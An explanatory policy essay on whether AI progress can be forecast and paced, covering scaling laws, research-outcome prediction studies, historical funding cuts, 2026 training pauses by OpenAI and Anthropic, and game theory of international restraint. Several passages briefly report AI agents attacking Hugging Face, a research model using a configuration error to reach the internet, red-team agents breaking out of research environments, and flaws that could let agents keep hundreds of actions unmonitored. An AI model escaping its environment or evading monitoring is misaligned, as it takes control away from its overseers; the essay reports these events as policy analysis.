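The best predictions in AI come from scaling laws, which are curves relating a model's error, or loss, to its training compute, like those Gundlach and colleagues used. Researchers fit a curve to small runs and extend it to large ones. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes accurately predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Few of the forecasts in the table were nearly this precise.

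Particular abilities are less predictable. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using training runs up to 1,000 times smaller. But GPT-4 did very well on a reasoning test where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time.

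*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that some surprises come from the way people measure success. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of getting each one right is *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises steadily from 80% to 95%, the success rate rises from 11% to 60%. A regulator who tested single steps could see the change coming, but she would first have to know which task to break into steps, and she couldn't do that for a dangerous use that nobody had thought of.

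A scaling law also applies only to a known design. Researchers can use one to predict how well a transformer ten times larger will perform, but nobody could have derived the transformer from the scaling of older designs. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation between European languages, and mentioned plans to try it on images, audio and video. A licensing panel reviewing the project would probably still have seen it as a better and cheaper method of machine translation.

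### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether anyone can tell which research ideas will work. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. For 45 pairs about language models, they recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, most of whom had published on their topic. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the majority of the five was right 48.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

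The 45 pairs came from a deliberately difficult part of the test set, and nine minutes is less than a licensing panel would spend. But a panel would face difficult cases too. The researchers were also often misled by mathematically complicated ideas that did not work.

Wen and colleagues then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a similar experiment with much smaller models of 8 billion parameters. Both teams asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once and then chose the same idea again would score 50%.

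| Test | Predictor | Correct | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 difficult pairs | Majority of five experts | 48.9% | 50% |
| | Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% | 50% |
| | Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 64.4% | 25–50% |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | GPT-4.1 without the training | 51.9% | 25–50% |
| | Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 77% | 25–50% |
| Wen and colleagues, 33 unpublished pairs | Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 63.6% | 25–50% |
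| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs on language tasks | GPT-5 | 61.1% | 25–50% |
| | Trained small model | 77.1% | 25–50% |
| Mule and colleagues, 705 pairs in other fields | GPT-5 | 46.0% | 25–50% |
| | Best trained small model | 49.1% | 25–50% |

Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs, it was right on about 65% of those. The trained models clearly learned something, and the 77% that Wen and colleagues report is the more impressive of the two results because at least one idea in each pair came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Mule and colleagues split their main set so that training and test ideas came from the same years, which gave their model some hindsight that a regulator would lack.

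The unpublished pairs are the closest to a regulator's situation, because nobody could have read about the results. The system got 21 of these 33 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair set a new idea against an existing baseline, so a simple rule such as always picking the baseline might have scored quite well. The drop outside language tasks is another reason for caution, since a truly new kind of method would be even less like the training examples.

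A licensing body would also have to give reasons, and the models are poor at this. Mule and colleagues' most accurate model on language tasks gave only an answer. Another, which they trained to explain its answers, scored 71.4%, but its explanations were often superficial claims that no court would accept as grounds for refusing a licence. For example, some explanations were that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

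### Perceptrons and the Lighthill report

Funders have already steered AI research by a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a different approach, set out its limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the network should answer 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron with a single layer answers 1 if

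*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights and *t* is a threshold. To be right when only one input is 1, both weights must be greater than *t*, so their sum must be greater than 2*t*. To be right when both inputs are 0, *t* cannot be negative, so 2*t* is at least as large as *t*. The sum of the weights is therefore greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are 1.

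A network with two layers can solve this problem easily. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers might help, but they judged that extending their analysis to such networks would probably lead nowhere. Their proofs were correct but did not establish this forecast. American agencies put most of their AI money into symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols. Support for neural networks had begun to decline before the book appeared, so the book was not the only cause, but it gave funders a respectable reason not to fund them.

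In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the whole field of AI. In his 1973 report, he concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on small problems failed when the number of possibilities exploded. He mainly criticised robotics and general problem-solving, not neural networks. The council cut its support for AI, and substantial research continued at only a few universities until a new government programme began in 1983.

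A few researchers kept working on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which can train networks with several layers, and after AlexNet's success in 2012 neural networks became the dominant approach in the field. It is hard to say how much the years of low funding delayed progress. Computers of the 1970s were far too slow for anything like AlexNet, so generous funding might have produced the methods sooner without producing the results much sooner.

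People often cite this case as a warning against pessimism, but it also illustrates a risk of controlling AI at the research level. Suppose a government in 1970 had feared powerful AI and asked the leading experts what to restrict. Many would have named symbolic programs. The government might then have restricted those and left neural networks alone as a harmless dead end, even though neural networks later led to today's most capable AI.

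### The cost of moving scientists

Even a government that predicts correctly has to get researchers to change direction. The economist Kyle Myers measured how much money this takes by studying how biomedical scientists responded when NIH offered grants for particular topics. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of his paper, in which he found that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply an ordinary budget of about $330,000. Myers calls a change of that size in a scientist's work qualitatively small. In the abstract of the final version, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he omits the specific figure but still describes switching costs as large. He adds that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

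At $1 million each, shifting 10,000 AI researchers to slightly different topics would cost $10 billion a year. This estimate is rough, because AI researchers have different skills and much higher salaries. A government that wanted differential technological development could probably afford to draw some of them into safety work, but it could hardly outbid the companies for most of them.

A ban doesn't have to offer researchers more money to change topics, but the difficulty of switching still affects how it works. Researchers who lose permission to work on one topic will want to move to a closely related one, where their skills are most valuable. Someone who may no longer design better forms of attention, for example, might work on making existing ones run faster on chips. The regulator would then receive many applications for research just outside the banned area, which are the hardest to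 judge.

### What a licensing body could foresee

A regulator could forecast the overall pace of AI well enough to plan a few years ahead. The forecasts would often be wrong by a year or more, but she could correct them as new measurements came in, much as Lifland and colleagues would adjust their limits. She could also foresee the broad direction of work already under way, because companies have to order chips and build data centres long before they use them. Her forecasts of even the broad direction ten or twenty years ahead would be doubtful, as they would have been in 1970.

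Single results are much harder to predict. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed projects would lead to a major gain in capability, and that a panel could correctly classify 77% of these and 77% of the harmless ones. This assumption is generous, since the trained models only had to say which of two ideas was better. The panel would stop about eight of the ten, along with about 228 harmless projects. At the experts' accuracy of roughly 50%, it would stop five of the ten and 495 of the others, which is no better than choosing half the projects at random.

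A rule that waits for evidence would require less foresight. Developers could test an idea in small models without permission, but would have to show the results before each large increase in scale. The regulator could then extrapolate from the measured trend and stop the work while it was still fairly easy to change. This would be too late only if the method was already dangerous in small models. If the panel could not recognise such a method from its description, requiring a licence for every experiment might not have stopped it either.

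## Whether companies and states hold back in practice

A rule that tells developers to stop at some point works only if they actually stop. The first large public test came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

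No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May, Google told developers that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is pausing or is just between large training runs.

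### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more lasting promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. It dropped this pledge from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

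That exception applies when a company has the most to lose from pausing, because a rival close behind could take the lead. It may also apply most of the time. Dario Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

When Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators in. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that slowing down still depended on others. Companies would have to coordinate, which Amodei thought would require an antitrust exemption from the American government, and democracies would then have to negotiate with authoritarian states. Two months later, however, Anthropic announced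 that it had unilaterally delayed a training run.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In its research clusters, the company immediately stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August.

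In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

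Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Its next delay was more unusual because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

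| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training environments | Several weeks |
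| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Work with less capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research; releases of finished models | At least six weeks, until January 2027 at the earliest |

### Stopping a training run without stopping research

Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. UA.News reports that he expects this to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Anthropic postponed a large run but kept looking for better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, and kept doing so during the six-week delay, the January run will need about 12% less compute than a November run to reach the same capability. At a tenfold yearly rate, it will need about 23% less.

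Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Many useful experiments need little compute, so this transfer could slow the search for better methods more than the delay does.

OpenAI's pauses were shorter but interfered more directly with research, because they stopped its best models from running code and using tools inside the company. The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than either pause did. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If all the work on a fixed set of chips needed this monitoring, the company would get about 17% less done, the equivalent of losing almost nine weeks a year. The real loss is smaller because not all of its work is monitored inference, but the loss continues after training resumes.

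A company can delay a release without holding back its research. Tech Trenches' sceptical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said the delay had probably reduced the company's lead significantly. But Anthropic could still use what it had learned from Mythos in its own research during those months.

### What outsiders can check

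Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter replies that somebody would probably expose such a trick.

Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. This is better evidence than the essay because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The delay is therefore probably real, but its length depends on the original start date, which only Anthropic knew. An evaluator inside the company could use computer logs to confirm when a run began, but not when it would otherwise have begun. To prove a delay, a company would have to give evaluators its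 training schedule in advance.

OpenAI's September pause had a clearer beginning and end, but the company did not promptly disclose that it had ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

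These pauses show that a large company can stop expensive work at short notice and restart it, but they are weak evidence that one would stop for years. Three of the four followed security incidents, when the company had its own reasons to repair its systems, and in every case the company itself decided when it was ready to resume. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two for safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Gaining one year would take nearly nine delays of six weeks.

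The commercial effect of a longer pause is also unknown. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Customers would notice the missing model only months later, and only if a competitor had a better one by then. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific ones may be able to. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

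### Koonin's two arguments about incentives

Governments would have to hold back for much longer than these companies have, and Koonin doubts they would. He argues that states keep agreements when they lose little by complying and break them when they would lose a lot. He mainly draws on the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements. Cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on particular industries, while the benefits arrive slowly and go partly to countries that do nothing. Koonin expects AI to be harder still, because a country that holds back also gives up military and intelligence advantages, and the temptation to cheat grows as those advantages become more decisive. In his view, democracies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional.

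The climate comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, but the leading AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, so each government can respond directly if it catches the other cheating. A country that loses control of a dangerous model may also be the first country it harms. Koonin's general rule is hard to test because one can call any obligation easy after a state has kept it. Governments have abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and doing so was not obviously easy. Outsiders can confirm little about Anthropic's delay, so American compliance might also be less visible than he assumes.

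Koonin also argues that no administration could keep up AI restraint indefinitely, because voters such as doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers would all have reasons to oppose it. Nuclear restraint required most countries to give up only a weapon, but AI restraint would require them to give up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and economic growth.

This is a stronger objection to a ban on using AI than to a halt in training. Under most proposals for a halt, a hospital could keep its current diagnostic software. It would lose future improvements, which might be very valuable, but people usually fight harder to keep something they already have. Koonin could reply that the missed improvements would grow every year, and patients would know about them.

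He also thinks public resistance to AI is overwhelmingly directed at its uses, such as hiring and policing, rather than at frontier development. That was a reasonable reading in June 2026, but opinion seems to have shifted since. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how existing anger about data centres merged with fear of misaligned agents after the Hugging Face attack. Such fear could help a government begin a slowdown, but it might fade long before a ten-year pause ended.

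### What laboratory employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories warned that automated research might make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

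The signatories agree with much of Koonin's diagnosis. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI comments that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, adds that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Koonin treats these incentives as a fixed limit on policy, but the signatories hope to change them by making restraint easier to check. Signing is much easier than stopping, so the statement is better evidence that many researchers want the option than that their employers would use it.

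### When mutual restraint is stable

A simple game shows how checking could change the incentives. Suppose countries A and B each choose to hold back or race. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

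Now suppose they agree to hold back, and that with probability *q* inspectors detect secret racing early enough for the other side to race too. A cheater who is caught gets 1, and one who escapes gets 4. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*

Holding back is worth 3, so the agreement is stable if *q* is greater than one third. More generally, let *T* be the payoff from racing alone, *R* the payoff when both hold back and *P* the payoff when both race. If *T* is greater than *R*, and *R* is greater than *P*, restraint is stable when

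*q* > (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

Koonin's warning about decisive military advantages implies that *T*, the payoff from racing alone, will rise. If it were 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need a 78% chance of catching a cheater before one side gained a decisive lead.

If AI is dangerous enough to the country that builds it, racing alone might be worth only 2. Holding back would then be best for A as long as B did the same, even without a threat of punishment. But A would still have to trust B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A should hold back only if *p* is above one half. Verification would then help mainly by reassuring each side that the other is holding back.

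Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, by leaving Chinese companies less to copy. In the game, this lowers China's payoff from racing while America holds back. If that payoff fell from 4 to 3.5, the required chance of catching China cheating would drop from 33% to 20%. America's temptation to cheat would stay the same. The effect would weaken as China caught up, since a country cannot gain much by copying a rival it has already matched, so this is a better argument for starting a domestic slowdown than for keeping one going for a decade.

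Verification cannot help if one side prefers a race to mutual restraint, so that its payoff from racing (*P*) is greater than its payoff from restraint (*R*). Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Thezvi asks whether he would still object to an indefinite pause if everybody joined it. The answer matters because better inspections would address a concern about rivals, but not the objection that a pause would forgo too many benefits.

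### The positions of the governments

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei also supports tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls reduce the risk of cheating, but they might also make an agreement harder to reach, because a government that sees a pause as a way to keep it behind will value mutual restraint less.

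The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The channel could reduce the danger that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, but it relies on each government to report its own accidents and does not commit either side to train less.

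On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to measures including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The measures concern supervision within each company, and the companies still decide the pace of training. An auditor with enough access to confirm what a company had stopped could still help with pacing later.

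Trump may not decide American policy alone. Lotz reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are already wary of the industry.

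Sacks's charge fits some of the proposed rules better than others. Large companies can bear the costs of audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. An audit costing $50 million would take 5% of a $1 billion budget, but only about 0.06% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026. A limit on how fast the frontier can advance would instead restrict the leaders most and give smaller companies time to catch up. A self-interested proposal might still reduce risk, so the charge is a reason to examine a rule's details rather than reject it outright.

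A leaked draft bill gives critics some support. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had promoted the bill in Congress, and it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. After the leak in October, Anthropic said it would revise the part about state rules. In his November essay, Amodei takes a stricter position and would let states go further than federal law in most areas, but his proposed speed limit had no bill text, sponsor or committee.
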